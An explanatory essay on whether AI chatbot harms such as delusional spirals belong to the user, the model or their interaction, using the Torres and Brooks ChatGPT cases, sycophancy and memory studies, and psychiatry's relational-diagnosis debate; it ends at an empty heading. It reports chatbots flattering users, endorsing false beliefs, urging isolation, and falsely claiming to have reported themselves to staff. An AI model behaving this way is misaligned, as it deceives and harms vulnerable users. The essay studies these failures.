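# Should some AI failures be attributed to the human-AI pair rather than the model?

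## What attributing a failure to the pair means

Pair attribution is the claim that a harmful pattern is a property of the interaction between a user and an AI system, not of either one alone. It is mostly applied to chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and to harms that take weeks or months to build. The main example is the delusional spiral, a long exchange in which a user grows steadily more confident of a false and implausible belief. Another is emotional overreliance, in which a user's dependence on an AI for emotional support has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to their autonomy. Psychiatrists argued for decades over the similar question of whether a disorder can belong to a relationship rather than a person. The question is a practical one for chatbots because a clinician, incident investigator or court may have to work out from a very long chat log what went wrong, and whether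 to attribute it to the user, the AI system or their interaction.

### Torres and Brooks

Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant, began using ChatGPT for office tasks in early 2025. *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink* (eWeek, 2025), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that the conversations changed when he started asking about simulation theory, the idea that reality is an illusion under outside control. As his questions grew stranger, so did the replies. One told him he was a "Breaker", a soul planted in a false system to wake others in it. Others suggested that he abandon friends and family, and described the anaesthetic ketamine as a "temporary pattern liberator". *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Torres took more ketamine and cut ties with his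 family. When he finally confronted the chatbot, it replied that it had lied to him and manipulated him, had done the same to twelve other people, and was now undergoing a "moral reformation". But Torres then came to believe that he was responsible for protecting ChatGPT's morality.

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lives near Toronto, had used ChatGPT for a couple of years before anything went wrong. Michigan Public (2026) quotes him as saying he had asked it whether his dog would die from eating shepherd's pie. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. On 6 May 2025, after watching a video about pi with his son, Brooks asked ChatGPT idle questions about whether mathematics describes nature, and remarked that it looked like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world. ChatGPT called this incredibly insightful. He speculated that numbers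 might change over time. Thirty-six messages in, ChatGPT was crediting him with ideas that leading physicists had barely begun to whisper.

The exchange lasted nearly three weeks, and Nolan (2025) puts it at about 300 hours and more than a million words. Brooks supplied the first idea and a sense that he had always been meant for something greater. ChatGPT supplied most of the applications: breaking modern encryption, writing to security agencies to warn them, and decoding messages from space. When the agencies did not answer, it told him that at least one of them was probably watching him. Even the theory's name, "chronoarithmics", is hard to attribute to just one of them. Milton credits it to the chatbot, while Futurism, a technology news site, reports that Brooks asked for help with a name and the two settled on one.

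Brooks repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether he was deluded, and it reassured him more than fifty times. Four friends to whom he sent screenshots were enthusiastic. When his brother told him to snap out of it, Brooks played the matter down. He also consulted Gemini, Google's chatbot, twice. The first time, he presented the theory as his discovery, and Gemini replied that, if it held up, he had a mind almost without precedent. On 24 May he asked instead, as a hypothetical, what the odds were that such a claim was wrong, and Gemini put the chance of its being right close to zero. Brooks spent half an hour passing messages between the two chatbots and stopped believing the theory. He has since left his job to work for the Human Line Project, a support group that had counted almost 300 such cases by the time Chandra and colleagues wrote, and he is suing OpenAI.

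What Brooks typed made some difference to the outcome, though there is a good case that the model failed. The OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, attributes the harm to ChatGPT's responses. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, ran the company's own safety tools on one conversation of more than 200 messages. Milton reports that the chatbot agreed with Brooks unwaveringly in 86% of them and flattered him as unique in 91%. But a failure of the model alone does not explain why the same service had given him years of recipes and work emails without incident, or why Gemini gave him opposite answers in the same month.

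Another explanation is that the user was ill. Neither man had a recorded history of mental illness, but Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues caution in *The Rise of “AI Psychosis”* that this does not settle the question, since a vulnerability can go unrecognised or unreported, and press reports cannot establish a cause. They add that potent cannabis can worsen psychosis, and Brooks was smoking it compulsively by the end. These points are fair, but a chatbot can contribute to a delusion even when the user is clearly ill. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a clinical case report, describes a patient whose drug use was an evident cause. His chatbot engaged with his experiences at length and recast them as a spiritual awakening, which then made up a considerable part of the delusion. Drugs may account for his mania, but they do not account for the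 content of his delusion.

### Where a reply comes from

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. To reply, the model predicts one piece, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the lengthened text. The text it works from is its context. Roine, Refsum and Rettberg (2026) explain in *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* that the context consists of any standing instructions from the developer plus the conversation so far. During a conversation the model stays the same while the context changes, and the user writes every other message in the conversation.

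Once an excited message and an excited answer are both in the context, more excitement is a likely continuation, and this already accounts for a good deal of drift. Roine and colleagues trace this in the conversation that the journalist Kevin Roose had with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. After many questions about its feelings, the chatbot declared its love for him. When he asked for help buying a rake, it went back to acting as a search engine.

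Many chatbots also have a memory. Software extracts short notes from past conversations and pastes the relevant ones into the context of a new conversation. OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory in this way in April 2025, weeks before Brooks asked about pi. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested how such systems affect sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and validate what the user says, whether or not it is true. They prompted a language model to play a user who voiced a misconception in one conversation, then asked the chatbot a question on which that misconception would mislead it. They counted how often the chatbot switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it answered correctly without any context. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 switched 1.6% of the time with the whole earlier conversation in context, and 40.2% of the time when a commercial memory system,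 Mem0, had reduced the conversation to notes.

The notes tended to include the user's claim but omit the correction. On moral questions under Mem0, the rate was similar whether the assistant had originally supported the misconception (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%), but it fell to 6.9% if the user had accepted the criticism. So the later answer depended far more on what the user had conceded in the earlier conversation than on what the assistant had said.

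Sycophancy starts in training. After a model has learned from text, its developer usually has people score sample replies, then adjusts the model towards the kind that scores well. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, point out that these people, like most people, enjoy having their beliefs confirmed, and that validation feels good in the short term. A model that scores well by agreeing will learn to agree, even if nobody intended it. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that was so fawning that users complained. The company withdrew it within days and attributed the problem partly to its use of user feedback in training. Brooks asked his question about pi about a week later, so withdrawing the worst version was evidently not enough. Other people's ratings had already trained the model to flatter before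 Brooks typed anything, and he supplied the idea that it flattered.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students use a study chatbot for two weeks, then asked five models for personal advice with and without the students' histories. Adding a memory profile distilled from the history raised agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. They suggest that sycophancy may depend on the interaction and not be a fixed property of the model. That seems half right, because how far a chatbot bends to its user also varies from model to model. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change, and Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even when the added conversation was synthetic and came from no participant.

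*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) also found that failures in real spirals depended on both the conversation and the model. The researchers replayed 589 stretches of conversation, from 18 people who had reported psychological harm, to a range of newer models. When the user had voiced suicidal thoughts, adding 350 earlier messages to the context raised the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. But on identical histories, behaviours in the study's "delusional" category appeared in 11.2% of replies from GPT-5.4-mini and about 70% of those from one version of Grok 4.20.

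A user partly causes a chatbot's behaviour late in a long conversation, because different earlier messages would have produced different later replies. This does not by itself mean that the user shares the blame for a failure.

### Three claims that sound alike

"It was the interaction" can be a causal claim that both parties contributed to the harm, a descriptive claim that the pattern can only be described at the level of the interaction, or a moral or legal claim that both parties are accountable for the harm. Pair attribution is the descriptive claim. Dohnány and colleagues make it when they describe risks that neither humans nor chatbots would generate alone. They call the mechanism bidirectional belief amplification, a feedback loop in which user and chatbot each strengthen the other's expression of a false belief, and compare it to folie à deux, the older psychiatric name for a delusion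 shared by two closely connected people.

A mathematical model by Chandra and colleagues helps to distinguish the claims. An imaginary user starts out undecided, at 50%, about a yes-or-no fact. In each round she voices an opinion, drawn at random in proportion to her current belief. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence and reports one, and she updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. With probability π the chatbot is sycophantic and reports whatever, true or false, will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced. Otherwise it picks a piece of evidence at random and reports it truthfully. A run counts as a catastrophic spiral if she becomes at least 99% sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds. This almost never happens at π = 0. It is significantly more common at π = 0.1, and at π = 1 it happens in half of all runs.

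This user reasons flawlessly from what she knows. Her only error is believing that the chatbot is impartial, and that ignorance is hardly a fault. Her messages still help cause the spiral, because the chatbot takes its direction from them. A person can therefore contribute to a failure without being to blame for it. Similarly, the enthusiasm of Brooks's four friends encouraged him, but few people would hold them responsible for what followed.

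The causal claim does not imply the descriptive one either. Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that mixes in random inventions regardless of what the user thinks. Some users still spiral, and they contribute by believing what they read. But we can describe that fault without mentioning the pair, by saying that the chatbot makes things up. The sycophantic chatbot's fault is harder to describe without the user, because its rule doesn't favor the falsehood. In other runs, the same rule leads the same user to a confident belief in the truth. To explain why this run ended in delusion, one has to cite what the user said and what the chatbot answered, in order.

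One reasonable objection is that the failure belongs to the chatbot alone, since only the chatbot follows the rule "flatter the user" and setting π to zero nearly eliminates the spirals. This is correct about remedies and may well be correct about blame. The descriptive claim still holds, but the objection shows how modest it is. Jutla and colleagues object instead that a folie à deux requires two individuals, and a language model is not an individual. They prefer the image of Narcissus, captivated by his own reflection. Their objection counts against the psychiatric label more than against the feedback loop, since a loop needs two components but they don't both have to be minds.

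### Four verdicts, and what to establish first

A case can end in any of four verdicts, or in a combination of them.

- The model: it would have behaved this way with most people who raised the subject. The gap between models on identical histories is evidence of this kind.
- The user: he or she would have reached much the same belief with a different chatbot, or with a search engine.
- The pair: the pattern needed both this user's messages and this chatbot's way of responding to them, and replacing either would have ended it.
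- The company's product decisions: someone chose the instructions, the memory, the amount of testing and the release date, and a different choice would have prevented the harm.

Product decisions are easy to overlook as a cause of failure, because "ChatGPT" names both a model and the product around it. Bensal and colleagues found that memory raised sycophancy in all five models they tested, and concluded that the weakness lies in the memory layer rather than in any one family of models. In Brooks's case, one possible cause is the memory update. Another is the testing of GPT-4o, which Milton says OpenAI squeezed into a week after giving the previous model six months (the company denies cutting corners). A third is that ChatGPT told Brooks it had reported itself to OpenAI's staff, when no such function existed. Milton also argues that OpenAI had everything it needed to prevent the spiral, since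 its own tools picked out the bad messages. That conclusion is premature, because Adler ran those tools afterwards, on a conversation already known to have gone wrong, and Milton gives no figure for how many harmless conversations they would also flag.

On the public evidence, Brooks's case looks like a failure of the pair that product decisions made more likely. The exchange in which Gemini undermined the belief is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because three things changed at once on 24 May: the model, the weeks of history behind the question, and the wording of the question. Any of them might explain why Gemini's answer was different.

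Someone judging a case therefore has to establish several things, and the order matters because an investigator who starts with blame will read the log looking for a culprit.

1. What the record is. This means the whole log, with dates, model versions, memory settings and, where the company will release them, its instructions. Excerpts mislead: Roine and colleagues note that Brooks, now a campaigner, has probably selected the passages that suit his case, and that lawyers do the same in their complaints.
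2. What the harm was and how it grew: what the user came to believe or do, when each element first appeared, and which side introduced it.
3. What state the user was in beforehand and away from the screen, including sleep, drugs and company. A clean medical record is weak evidence of good health.
4. Whether the pattern would have survived a different chatbot, or a different user, changing one at a time.
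5. Whether a description of one side is enough. If it is, the failure does not belong to the pair, however much both sides contributed.
6. Who could have foreseen the harm, and who was in a position to stop it.

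## How psychiatry argued over diagnosing relationships

A relational diagnosis is a psychiatric diagnosis of a relationship between people rather than of one person. The argument over whether to allow such diagnoses has mostly been about the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). Clinicians, researchers, insurers and courts all use the DSM, so its contents matter. The World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD) serves a similar purpose internationally and covers all of medicine. From the late 1980s, a group of American family psychiatrists and psychologists tried to get relational diagnoses accepted in the DSM. They argued that a marriage, or the relationship between a mother and her son, could have something wrong with it that neither person had alone. Pair attribution makes the same kind of claim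 about a human and a chatbot. The group lost on the main point but won several smaller ones.

### Twenty years of proposals

The Committee on the Family of the Group for the Advancement of Psychiatry, an American professional body, made an early case for diagnosing relationships. Psychiatrists in the United States officially held a "biopsychosocial" model, in which mental illness has biological, psychological and social sides. In *The challenge of relational diagnoses* (1989), the committee argued that nobody could seriously apply this model while ignoring how people deal with one another. It wanted the next edition of the manual, DSM-IV, to give relational syndromes a definite place.

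DSM-IV, published in 1994, gave relational problems a marginal place, listing them among its V-codes under the heading "Other conditions that may be a focus of clinical attention". A V-code marks a reason for seeing a clinician that is not itself a disorder. *Relationship problems and the DSM* (Heyman, Slep and colleagues, 2009) criticized the manual for giving no criteria for these codes, which left each clinician to decide what counted. DSM-IV also included the Global Assessment of Relational Functioning (GARF), a scale from 1 to 100 for rating how well a couple or family functions. A low score records that they are doing badly without naming a disorder. *Relational Diagnosis* (Lebow, 2015) credits the scale's inclusion to a campaign by the psychiatrist Lyman Wynne and his colleagues.

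The committee tried again in *A model for the classification and diagnosis of relational disorders* (1995). It objected that DSM-IV had left out severe couple dysfunction and family violence involving the abuse of children or the elderly. It argued that these conditions can exist without severe mental illness in any one family member. It described two relational disorders in the manual's style and proposed adding relational disorders as a class to Axis I, where DSM-IV listed most mental disorders. The proposal deliberately excluded the ordinary problems that lead couples to see a therapist.

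In 2002 the American Psychiatric Association took up the idea in a research agenda for DSM-5, then called DSM-V. Michael First, who had edited DSM-IV, and nine co-authors defined relational disorders as "persistent and painful patterns of feelings, behavior, and perceptions" that involve two or more people in an important relationship. *Issues for DSM-V* (Denton, 2007) notes that the group named the lack of proper provision for such disorders as one of the two most important gaps in DSM-IV. Newspapers covered the proposal, sometimes unkindly. The psychiatrist Adam Blatner wrote *Thinking About the Diagnosis of Relational Disorders* (2002) in response to a Time column that mocked psychiatry for its growing list of diagnoses.

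Later proposals gave the manual's editors more options. *Describing relationship problems in DSM-V* (Beach, Kaslow and colleagues, 2006) reviewed several ways to include relationships in the manual, two of which Denton describes. One was to write criteria for the V-codes and then move them into the official part of the manual. The other was to leave the list of disorders unchanged and mention important relational processes in the text on existing disorders, such as the effect of a critical or over-involved family on schizophrenia. Heyman and colleagues defined relational problems as clinically significant patterns that occur "between or among individuals" and bring distress, disability, or a raised risk of death, pain or loss of freedom. This is almost the same as DSM-IV's definition of a mental disorder, except that DSM-IV's patterns occur in an individual.

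### What the supporters could show

First and his ally David Reiss argued that some problems disappear when people are with someone else. Spouses who attack each other may divorce and then have normal relationships with other people, and a parent may abuse one child and get on well with another. "If you look at a person in isolation, you see nothing," First says in Deseret News' *Psychiatrists debate relationship mental illnesses* (2002), and he concludes that the disorder is in the relationship.

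The premise is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a trait can belong to one person and appear only with certain people. Similarly, a woman with a peanut allergy is well until she eats peanuts, but doctors still say the allergy is hers. To rule out a trait in the husband, First would have needed figures showing that a violent husband is no more likely than other men to be violent towards his next wife. He gave the newspaper clinical examples instead. Allan Brooks's case calls for the same caution. He had used ChatGPT for recipes and emails for years without incident, which shows that the trouble needed a trigger, but not that ChatGPT lacked a standing tendency to flatter.

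An older version of the claim is harder to dismiss. Jacob Moreno, the inventor of psychodrama, held that otherwise healthy people could have a sick relationship and that otherwise sick people could have a healthy one. Blatner recounts this with approval. If both claims are true, the health of a relationship can't simply be the sum of the health of its members. But this too rests on clinical observation, and most of the research Denton cites is instead about how families affect people who already have a diagnosis.

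The evidence is better on that question. Denton cites a Finnish adoption study on how genetic risk of schizophrenia interacts with family life, a meta-analysis linking family atmosphere to psychiatric relapse, and work on marriage and recovery from depression. Foran, Whisman and Beach (2015), in *Intimate Partner Relationship Distress in the DSM-5*, add an Ontario survey in which 24.5% of people who had had a psychiatric disorder in the past year reported a troubled relationship with their spouse, compared with 8.9% of everyone else. A survey like this can't show whether the disorder or the troubled relationship came first, and the supporters didn't claim it could. Foran and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which symptoms strain a marriage and the strain adds stress that prolongs the symptoms. This feedback loop is much like the one proposed for delusional spirals, though in their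 account it sustains one partner's illness.

Supporters also argued from treatment results. Denton cites trials of family-based treatment in schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, and a ten-year review covering children. The results were good enough that the bodies accrediting American psychiatric training had come to regard courses in couple and family therapy as desirable. This is a strong reason to treat families but a weak reason to locate the disorder in the family, because a treatment can work by changing something other than the source of the problem. A diabetic does better when his whole household changes how it cooks, but the diabetes is still his. Similarly, if switching off a chatbot's memory ends a spiral, that shows the remedy was good but doesn't settle where the failure lay.

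The remaining argument was that, without agreed criteria, researchers cannot count relational problems, compare studies or tell whether treatment has worked. Supporters wrote such criteria and tested them, which their critics might have thought impossible.

The best results came from criteria for abuse and neglect of partners and children, which researchers developed largely in American military health agencies. *A case-controlled field study evaluating ICD-11 proposals for relational problems* (Heyman, Kogan and colleagues, 2018) summarises the trials. At first, staff at five sites agreed with expert reviewers in 50% of cases. Agreement rose to 92% by the final trial and was 91% when 41 sites around the world adopted the criteria. Much of the gain came from changing how staff made the decision. They agreed with the reviewers 75% of the time when they gave one overall judgement, and more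 than 90% of the time when they decided each criterion separately and software combined the answers. People classifying long chat logs could use the same procedure unchanged.

Heyman and colleagues put agreement between judges on the abuse criteria at a kappa of 0.66 to 0.89, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They said in 2009 that no DSM diagnosis of an individual had ever done as well. The comparison is a little unfair, since the staff in these trials were classifying only maltreatment, often with a computer to guide them, whereas an ordinary clinician has hundreds of diagnoses to choose from. A more awkward problem is that abuse is the least relational of all the relational problems. To apply the criteria, a clinician asks whether one person did a certain thing and whether it harmed the other, so a description of one side's conduct and its effect is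 most of what the diagnosis requires.

Agreement was lower, though still respectable, for a pattern that does need two people to describe. In *Parent–Child Relational Problem*, Wamboldt, Cordaro and Clarke (2015) tested criteria for a disturbed relationship between parent and child. They recruited 133 children aged 5 to 17 who were already in treatment, and their main caregivers. Two clinicians interviewed each pair within a fortnight, neither knowing the other's conclusion. The clinicians agreed with a kappa of 0.58, which the researchers rated as good, and about a third of the pairs met the criteria. So trained people can look at two parties together and mostly agree on whether something is wrong between them.

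In their 2018 study, which was closer to daily practice, Heyman and colleagues gave 738 mental health professionals in 65 countries four written cases each and randomly assigned them to use either the existing ICD-10 wording or the fuller wording proposed for ICD-11. The patients in the cases had depression or anxiety, a relational problem, both, or neither. With the new wording, clinicians judged the relational side correctly 78% of the time, compared with 70% with the old. They did almost as well on the individual diagnoses, at 77%. They were much worse at naming the particular relational problem. When the patient was also depressed, only 45% correctly recorded physical violence by a partner, and a third recorded no relational problem.

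None of these figures establishes whether a relational problem is a disorder, because two clinicians can agree perfectly that a couple is miserable even if misery is not an illness.

### Can a relationship have a dysfunction?

The DSM-IV definition of a mental disorder was an obstacle to diagnosing relationships. *What is a mental/psychiatric disorder*, a paper on how to revise that definition, reproduces its wording. Whatever originally caused it, a mental disorder must currently reflect a "behavioral, psychological, or biological dysfunction in the individual". A conflict between a person and society does not count unless it is a symptom of such a dysfunction. Under this definition, a bad marriage could help make someone depressed, but the disorder would belong to the person and not the marriage. Likewise, a chatbot can help cause a delusion that is now simply the user's.

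Robert Spitzer, who had edited an earlier edition, told First that it was one thing to call something a problem, but that calling it a disorder meant leaving the medical model. He and others had fought since the 1970s for this approach, which classifies mental illnesses much as other branches of medicine classify theirs. He also feared ridicule. Outside the meeting, Scientologists were spinning a roulette wheel to hand out diagnoses to passers-by. According to Deseret News, Reiss replied that psychiatry was now mature enough to recognise disorders as they appear in the clinic without worrying about who laughed. This adequately answers the fear of ridicule, but not Spitzer's objection about what "disorder" means.

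In a 2006 comment on the revision, First discussed the problem of the definition. Denton responded to it by predicting that advances in brain science would eventually make the DSM's symptom-based approach obsolete, and that there would be room for relational disorders once psychiatrists loosened what First had called its "intellectual straitjacket". This is a prediction more than an argument, and an odd one, since a psychiatry built on brain science seems more likely to look for disorders in individual brains than in relationships. Heyman and colleagues addressed the definition more directly by changing "in an individual" to "between or among individuals", but their version has no counterpart to the disputed clause about dysfunction.

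The philosopher Jerome Wakefield had given that clause its best-known interpretation in 1992. On his harmful dysfunction analysis, a disorder is a condition that harms a person, by the standards of their society, because some internal mechanism fails to do what natural selection shaped it to do. Someone who can't read because a stroke has damaged her brain has a disorder, while someone who can't read because nobody taught her does not, though she may be just as badly off. *A Reanalysis of Relational Disorders Using Wakefield's Theory of Harmful Dysfunction* (Boysen, 2008) applied this analysis to the relational proposals.

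When two people make each other miserable, sometimes a natural function has failed in one of them. A husband who hears a threat in every neutral remark may well have a disorder, and the marriage suffers from it. But sometimes nothing in either person has failed. Two people with quick tempers, each reacting to insults much as people do, can make a household violent, and on Wakefield's analysis that is harm without dysfunction. Paul McHugh, a former chairman of psychiatry at Johns Hopkins University, made a similar point to Deseret News. He said that perfectly normal people make mistakes in arithmetic, and that one looks for the problem in the arithmetic and not in their brains.

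A supporter might answer that the bond itself has a natural function. Denton starts from the claim that people are hardwired to seek attachment, and a bond that causes fear instead of safety could count as failing. This answer is only partly convincing, because the mechanisms of attachment evolved inside individuals. If one of them breaks down, the dysfunction seems to belong to an individual rather than to the relationship. If they all work and the relationship is still miserable, it's hard to say what natural function has failed.

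Wakefield's analysis is therefore a strong argument against calling a relationship disordered, but a much weaker one against pair attribution, which concerns a harmful pattern and doesn't have to call it an illness. McHugh meant his comparison as a criticism, but it lends some support to pair attribution. A person who isn't ill can still get a sum wrong, and you find the mistake by checking the working line by line.

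The question about function also changes with chatbots, because a chatbot has designers instead of an evolutionary history, and in principle one can ask them what they built it to do. But a model trained on people's approval may flatter them because its training rewarded flattery, even though its developer wanted something else. Whether that counts as a dysfunction depends on whether one takes the model's function to be what it was rewarded for or what its developer wanted.

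### Fluid patterns, families and insurers

Other critics cared less about the meaning of "disorder" than about what the label would do. Heru's *Relational Diagnoses and the DSM*, a published conversation between two psychiatrists at the University of Colorado, gives the clearest statement of their case. Both psychiatrists agreed that relationships matter enormously to patients, but Alison Heru, a family psychiatrist, opposed including relational diagnoses in the manual, while Marianne Wamboldt, who later ran the parent–child trial, defended it.

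In her column for The Hospitalist, *Is the Relational Approach to Diagnosis Possible or Desirable?*, Heru argued that relational patterns are too fluid to treat as fixed conditions. Her example was the critical or over-involved behaviour that some families show towards a relative with schizophrenia. She argued that this behaviour is a response to living with the illness and drops substantially once someone explains the illness to the family, so a manual that listed it would present a changing process as a fixed condition. She preferred the GARF because its scores can rise and fall without anyone being labelled pathological.

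Changeability alone doesn't rule out a diagnosis, since depression also comes and goes and is still in the manual. Some evidence also suggests that relationship distress is more than the low end of a scale. Foran and colleagues cite two studies that used taxometrics, statistical methods that test whether scores fall into distinct groups or along a continuum. Both found a distinct distressed group, which made up 20% of newlyweds in one study and 32% of all couples in the other. This supports a yes-or-no category, though a condition that affects nearly a third of couples sounds more like a common misfortune than a disease. On balance, Heru's warning holds as a point about method. A finding about a pattern that changes from month to month needs a date, and a finding about a chatbot that changes with every update also needs a model version.

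Heru also argued that behaviour which is pathological in one culture may be normal in another. The American proposals were open to this criticism. The philosopher Rachel Cooper, reviewing *A Research Agenda for DSM-V*, wrote that its discussion of relational disorders seemed quaint even from Europe, because it assumed that a family was a married couple with two or so children and that marital therapy existed to prevent divorce. Wamboldt replied to Heru that culture shapes the understanding of most illnesses. The Hmong, a people of South-East Asia, have traditionally attributed epileptic seizures to a spirit, but doctors still diagnose epilepsy.

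The reply only partly succeeds. A seizure is the same event whatever people think of it, but whether a mother is over-involved with her adult son depends on how involved mothers in that place are expected to be. Heyman and colleagues found in 2018 that a clinician's region made no significant difference to how accurately they identified relational problems, but the researchers had left all cultural and religious detail out of the cases. The result shows that clinicians in different countries can apply the same rule to the same text, not that the rule is right for every country. Region did matter when a case contained a relational problem and no individual disorder. Clinicians in Africa and South-East Asia correctly ruled out the individual disorder 67–68% of the time, compared with 85% for those in Europe.

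Another worry was blame. Heru said that American courts treat the DSM as the psychiatrist's bible, so anything in it becomes an "illness", with the consequences that label carries, and lawyers might use a family diagnosis against the family. Psychiatry already had a bad record of blaming families. In her column in The Hospitalist, Heru recalls the "schizophrenogenic mother", whom psychiatrists once held responsible for her child's schizophrenia. She also quotes a colleague, Larry Freeman, who worked on compensation claims by injured employees. In his experience, the other side commonly attributed a worker's distress to a "pre-existing condition" to deny that the injury had caused it. A company defending itself against a chatbot user would have a similar reason to blame the user's pre-existing condition.

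Wamboldt had two answers. The first was that naming a problem and talking about it reduces stigma, as happened with cancer. Heru countered with a study she had heard about, in which neighbours who had tolerated mentally ill people as merely odd began to shun them after learning that they had a biological disease. Neither gave enough evidence to settle the question. Wamboldt's second answer was better. Without a relational diagnosis, someone in the family gets an individual one, because that is the only way to obtain therapy, so the choice was between two kinds of label. Blatner similarly reports from clinical experience that once a family has agreed on which member is the problem, the others begin to excuse, patronise or dismiss that person, and the relationship gets worse.

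Some psychiatrists thought the category would keep growing indefinitely. When First raised the idea at a meeting of the American Psychiatric Association, he said that he was targeting only troubled family relationships, Deseret News reports. Bedirhan Üstün of the World Health Organization was among the doctors who doubted this limit would hold, and he remarked that road rage could be a relational disorder between a person and traffic. First had stated his intent, but the only limit of this kind in his definition was that the relationship be personal and important. Pair attribution could grow in the same way, because any outcome of a conversation depends to some extent on both sides. Unless it requires more than joint causation, it will apply to every outcome.

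The supporters admitted that money was part of their case. Many American insurers would not pay for therapy without a DSM diagnosis, and Wamboldt listed this among the reasons to create a diagnosis for relationships. In her column, Heru called this "a backward way of thinking". She was right, and Wamboldt partly conceded the point when she said that the DSM had to serve purposes beyond whatever insurers chose to do with it. Blatner suggested one manual to settle who pays and another to help clinicians think through what is going on. Similarly, one verdict on an AI failure may not serve both a court deciding whether to award damages and an engineer deciding what to repair.

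### What DSM-5 and ICD-11 kept

DSM-5 appeared in 2013 without a class of relational disorders. Foran and colleagues report that it expanded its description of distress between partners but kept such distress among the conditions that may be a focus of clinical attention. They add that the longer description will make no difference unless clinicians use the code. ICD-10 had scattered relational problems and maltreatment across several chapters, and its only entry for couples was the vague "Problems in relationship with spouse or partner". According to Heyman and colleagues, the working group for ICD-11 recommended bringing these problems together and spelling them out. ICD-11 also kept them out of its chapter on mental disorders, listing them as factors that influence health. *Self-Reporting DSM-5/ICD-11 Clinically Significant Intimate Partner Violence and Child Abuse* (2020) confirms that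 DSM-5 and the proposed ICD-11 both had criteria for violence between partners and for child abuse.

The supporters thus got their criteria, but relational problems were not classified as disorders. They had claimed that nobody could study these problems properly unless the manual recognised them. Heru had replied that researchers could develop measures without embedding them in the DSM, and she turned out to be right, since most of the testing took place while the problems had no official standing as disorders. Some family therapists had different objections. The American Family Therapy Academy protested that DSM-5 still ignored family and social context, while a minority, which Lebow says has shrunk over the years, rejected diagnosis altogether as foreign to thinking about families.

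ICD-10 contained one relational diagnosis, "sexual relationship disorder", which applied when an "abnormality" of sexual preference or gender identity made it hard for someone to form or keep a relationship with a sexual partner. Cochran, Drescher and colleagues (2014) reviewed it for the World Health Organization in *Proposed declassification of disease categories related to sexual orientation*. They noted that ICD diagnoses generally describe a disturbance in an individual, while this one was "dyadic by definition", meaning that it required two people.

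They recommended deleting the diagnosis, and ICD-11 dropped it. Couples have difficulties for many reasons, they argued, and ICD-10 had no disorder for couples whose troubles came from money, drink or boredom, so it shouldn't have one only for troubles involving sexual orientation or gender identity. The category had also been of no use. It had been in ICD-10 since 1990, but a search of three research databases in January 2014 found no scientific publications about it. Evidently, making a category official doesn't guarantee research on it, which further weakens the supporters' argument.

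The diagnosis was framed as one of the couple, but its wording traced their troubles to an abnormality in one partner. Attributing an AI failure to the human-AI pair can likewise put the fault on the user, if the reasons given for saying "the interaction failed" are all about the user's loneliness or credulity.

### Four places for a relationship in a diagnosis

The debate left several positions between recognizing a full relational disorder and not mentioning relationships. These are different claims, and each also applies to chatbots.

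The least committal position treats the relationship as a focus of treatment. A clinician records that a couple is in distress and works on that, without deciding what caused it or which partner has which disorder. DSM-5 and ICD-11 both adopted this position. It is often sufficient for a clinician whose patient is in the middle of a delusional spiral, because the clinician can get the patient to stop the conversation with the AI, or show it to a friend, before knowing whose failure it was. It doesn't help an investigator, who has to say what went wrong.

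Another option is to treat the relationship as a course modifier, meaning that one person has an illness and the relationship affects how long it lasts, how often it returns or what form it takes. Denton had this in mind when suggesting that the manual's text on schizophrenia should discuss the family. The man whose drug-induced mania took much of its spiritual content from a chatbot fits this description well. Applying this view requires evidence that the person was already ill, which is missing for Brooks and Eugene Torres.

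If the person was well beforehand, the relationship may be a risk factor. It would make illness more likely, as smoking makes lung cancer more likely, but the illness would still be the patient's own. *Relational Diagnosis* (2006), a review of the campaign's first two decades, describes a fallback plan along these lines. If the DSM would not take relational diagnoses, their supporters could publish a separate catalogue, with the mental illnesses that each pattern might lead to. Showing that a relationship is a risk factor requires evidence that it came before the illness, and a comparison with similar people who were not exposed. The Ontario survey had the comparison but lacked evidence about timing, and a collection of press reports about people who became deluded while using a chatbot has no comparison group.

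The last position is the one the campaign began with, that the relationship itself has the disorder. Pair attribution is its counterpart for AI failures, though it doesn't use the word "disorder". This position requires the most evidence: a pattern that independent judges can recognise, harm that comes from the pattern, and good reason to think that neither party would have produced it with someone else. The psychiatrists met the first requirement fairly well and had plenty of evidence of harm. They never had much evidence for the third, because nobody can repeat a marriage with a different spouse. With a chatbot, an investigator can at least give the same conversation to a different model and see what it replies.

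## Shared delusions and expressed emotion as precedents

The two closest psychiatric precedents for the chatbot cases are folie à deux, or shared delusion, and expressed emotion, a measure of how critical, hostile or over-involved a relative is towards a patient. High expressed emotion predicts relapse in the patient. Folie à deux looks more like what happened to Allan Brooks and Eugene Torres, but the evidence on expressed emotion is much better.

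### Who gave the delusion to whom

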